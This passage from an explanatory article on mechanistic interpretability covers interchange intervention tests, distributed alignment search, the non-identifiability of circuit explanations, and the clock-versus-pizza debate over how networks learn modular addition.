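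Circuit D, which silencing could not distinguish from A, passes the first swap but fails the second. Someone who tried all 16 pairs would notice the mismatch even without having thought of circuit D. All three failures occur when the source is 00, which is a good clue to what the unit carries.

Researchers summarise such results with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This accuracy is 100% for A and C, 81% for D and 63% for B.

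Scores below 100% are hard to interpret without a baseline. A unit connected to nothing would match the prediction in 11 of the 16 cases, or 69%, because the hypothesis predicts that those swaps leave the answer unchanged. B's unit scores 63%, which is below this baseline even though it might sound like partial support for the hypothesis.

### Learning where a variable is

In these circuits, each variable has its own unit. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to carry others. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes whether two inputs are both on. It has two hidden neurons:

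h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are on. One hypothesis is that h1 carries the first input and h2 the second. If so, taking 01 as the base and 11 as the source, replacing the base's h1 with the source's should give "true". But h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

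We looked in the wrong place. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mix of both. If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, h1 and h2 become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent, in a method they call distributed alignment search. They start with an arbitrary rotation, use it to make many swaps, and measure how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions. They then adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers then score the alignment on new swaps, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes.

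Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, the best learned alignment with this algorithm scored 100%, compared with 60% for a search through groups of neighbouring neurons. An algorithm that only stores the first object, and leaves everything else to the last step, scored about 50%, which is chance. (These were the best of three runs, scored on the swaps used for training.)

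A hypothesized algorithm can align perfectly with a model and still misdescribe what the model computes. In another experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, as "a man in a car" follows from "a man in a taxi". An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other aligned perfectly with BERT. But when Geiger and colleagues split the matching activations further, they could recover the identities of the two words almost perfectly. BERT had apparently stored both words there without yet working out how they were related. The alignment was perfect anyway because swapping the pair of words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation.

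The same check on the object-comparing networks found no stored identity of the first object, so those networks do seem to have computed whether the pair matches. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca, using a version that doesn't need a manual search for how many dimensions each variable occupies.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

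Identifiability is the question of whether the criteria for a correct explanation pick out only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or.

They first looked for circuits by running parts of the network alone, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then interpreted the circuits by trying to label every neuron in each one with a logic gate that fitted its activations.

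We can often label the same neuron in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0.1 for input 00, 0.5 for 01 and 10, and 0.9 for 11. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 0.7, it is an AND gate. Either label is acceptable as long as the labels on later neurons are consistent with it. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

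They also worked in the other direction, as in causal abstraction. They took two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for neurons that could carry the variables of each. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. (They counted only mappings that they couldn't extend to cover more activations.)

| What might have been unique | What they found |
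|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two they tested |
| The location of the variables | 159 perfect mappings across the two algorithms |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

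These totals overstate the disagreement about the algorithm. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the intact network uses, as with the alternative circuits in GPT-2. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

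Even when we know which algorithm a network implements, we may not know where in the network its variables are. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one valid alignment between a given network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that two systems can agree exactly under intervention without this showing where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network.

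### Mappings that do the work themselves

The swap test distinguished circuits A and D because we required a single unit to carry "both inputs on". If we drop that requirement, D can pass. The sum of its OR and EQUAL units is 2 on input 11 and 1 on every other input, so we could treat the sum as the variable. To swap it, we leave OR alone and change EQUAL until the sum equals its value on the source input. If, as before, the output unit subtracts EQUAL from OR and turns on when the result is above 0.5, all 16 swaps match the prediction, and D appears to use A's algorithm.

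One of these swaps, with 00 as the base and 11 as the source, sets EQUAL to 2 while OR is 0, a state D never enters by itself. The two circuits still respond differently when an experimenter holds the OR unit on. So whether D uses A's algorithm depends on which changes to the circuit we accept as changing one variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a similar case. Their circuit compares two pairs of objects, but one unit works out the final answer directly and the output copies it. A suitable mapping makes this circuit match the algorithm that checks each pair separately, and they ask whether we would want to say that the circuit implements it.

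Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof needs some assumptions, mainly these:

- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every possible output has some pattern of activations, in each layer, that would produce it.
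- The network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Under these conditions, an unrestricted mapping can in effect identify the inputs that produced the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only passes on the result.

The result does not apply to Circuit B, which breaks the first assumption. Both of its hidden units are off on 00 and on 11, so no mapping from them can recover whether both inputs are on. Sutter and colleagues think that language models usually come close to meeting the assumption, and prove that transformers almost surely meet it before training, if one ignores rounding.

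They then tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, using the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of language models. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". The algorithm uses the order to choose the name that appears only once.

With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models whose weights were still random. It also aligned with two small models that never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage. Linear mappings came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

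A random network doesn't choose names correctly, so a perfect score on one can't be a discovery about how it chooses them. Geiger and colleagues had run a similar check on random networks in 2023. They found that rotations could not raise the score in small networks, but could once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They took the result in small networks as a sign that the method doesn't create new behaviour.

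On the object-comparing task, the algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping Sutter and colleagues tried, including the non-linear ones. Further experiments suggested that their learned mapping was too simple, since the network's activations did seem to encode the first object.

### The clock and the pizza

It would be easier to dismiss these alternatives if networks trained on the same task always ended up with the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that they don't. Their networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. (The networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.)

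Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The **clock** algorithm then adds the two angles. For example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

The **pizza** algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the line at 15 degrees, and so is the midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1.

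Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't depend on c, so it rarely changes which answer scores highest, but it does change the margin.

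| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

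To find out which algorithm a network used, Zhong and colleagues ablated all but one circle in its representation of the numbers. The clock and pizza algorithms should produce different patterns of errors after this ablation. In a network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. In a standard transformer, accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers, which fits the clock algorithm. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, and attention provides a way to multiply.

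Interchange intervention accuracy might not have distinguished the two algorithms, because it usually counts only final answers. Suppose we run 6 + 7 modulo 12 but swap in the intermediate result from 10 + 3. Both algorithms still answer 1. The clock algorithm's score for that answer stays at 1, while the pizza algorithm's drops from 0.97 to 0.26, so a researcher would have to compare scores as well as answers to tell the algorithms apart.

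Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the trained networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they reanalysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and trained hundreds more. They grouped all the neurons that use the same circle and studied the shape of their joint activity, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern previously used to identify pizza networks.

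*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise treats the clock and pizza algorithms as low-level variants of a single, more abstract algorithm. That algorithm combines several approximate pieces of information about the answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem combines exact remainders.

The clock and the pizza are different formulas that give the same answers, so they still show that two algorithms can lie behind the same behavior, whatever trained networks do. Whether trained networks use both is less clear than it seemed in 2023. One group measured the pattern of output scores and the other measured the shape of activity inside the network, so both sets of measurements could be right. Even with access to every weight in a one-layer network, researchers still disagree about how it adds two numbers.

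### Which mappings to allow

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which class of mappings is permitted, and that researchers should choose the class to suit the purpose of the explanation. Rotations and other linear mappings are a natural choice because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information.

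A fair amount of evidence supports allowing only linear mappings. Researchers have found linear representations of many variables in language models, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks sometimes do. One that learned to repeat sequences stored the position of each symbol in the size of its activations instead of their direction, and a researcher who allowed only linear mappings would have missed this.

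Even linear mappings can find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows this with a neuron that has no effect on the rest of the network. The mapping uses a direction halfway between that neuron's direction and one that does affect the output.

A small calculation shows why that works. Suppose that the source and the base differ by 1 in the inert neuron and not at all in the direction that matters. If we swap the value along the diagonal between the neuron and that direction, both change by 0.5. The change in the direction that matters may be enough to change the network's answer. We would then wrongly conclude that the information in the inert neuron affects the output, when the swap itself had moved that information into the direction that matters.

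Another reply is to require that the mapping generalise. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it had low accuracy on sentences with other names. A mapping that captured how the model tracks the order of names should have worked for any names, so this one had probably memorised something about the training set. The same kind of mapping had scored 100% on new sentences with familiar names, so new sentences alone were not a hard enough test.

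This seems the most useful reply because it doesn't require researchers to know in advance how a network stores information. They can choose test inputs that differ from the training inputs in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm. Running the same search on a random network is a good additional check. Neither test would guarantee a unique explanation, but each would reject some of the mappings that perform the computation themselves.

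Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations if they predict what the network does and help people control it. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to correct a model's mistakes may not need to know which of two equally accurate accounts is true.

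The comparison with physics holds only if the explanations make the same predictions for every possible intervention on the network. Someone who mistook circuit D for A could correctly predict the result of silencing any of the hidden units and still be wrong about what happens when OR is held on. Before accepting two explanations, researchers should look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, as Fisher and colleagues did with their two models of the goldfish integrator.

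Choosing the simplest explanation won't always help either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different account because it involves one more neuron. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

Simplicity may matter more when an algorithm fits imperfectly. If a network makes a few mistakes, we can always write a more complicated algorithm that makes the same ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented something, such as by treating two different objects as the same. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 might be defensible for this reason, even though it doesn't account for some of the model's errors.

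### From causal relevance to causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for inferring mechanisms in brains and artificial networks. One is to distinguish causal relevance from causal role, which the paper illustrates with the zebra finches that recovered their songs after lesions and with self-repair in language models.

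They advise stating the operation a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. These predictions should cover where and when an intervention's effect will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay much the same.

Hu and colleagues give an example from the mouse brain of how a set of such predictions can reveal how parts work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons in a frontal motor area on both sides of the brain predicts which movement it will make. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side can therefore maintain the activity while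 the other is silenced, and then restore it in the other.

Experimenters looking for a component's effects tend to choose interventions that should have one, so they can easily neglect to test predictions that nothing will change. In the exclusive-or circuits, the EQUAL unit passed the test where a swap should have changed the answer on input 10, but failed the test where a swap should have left that answer unchanged.
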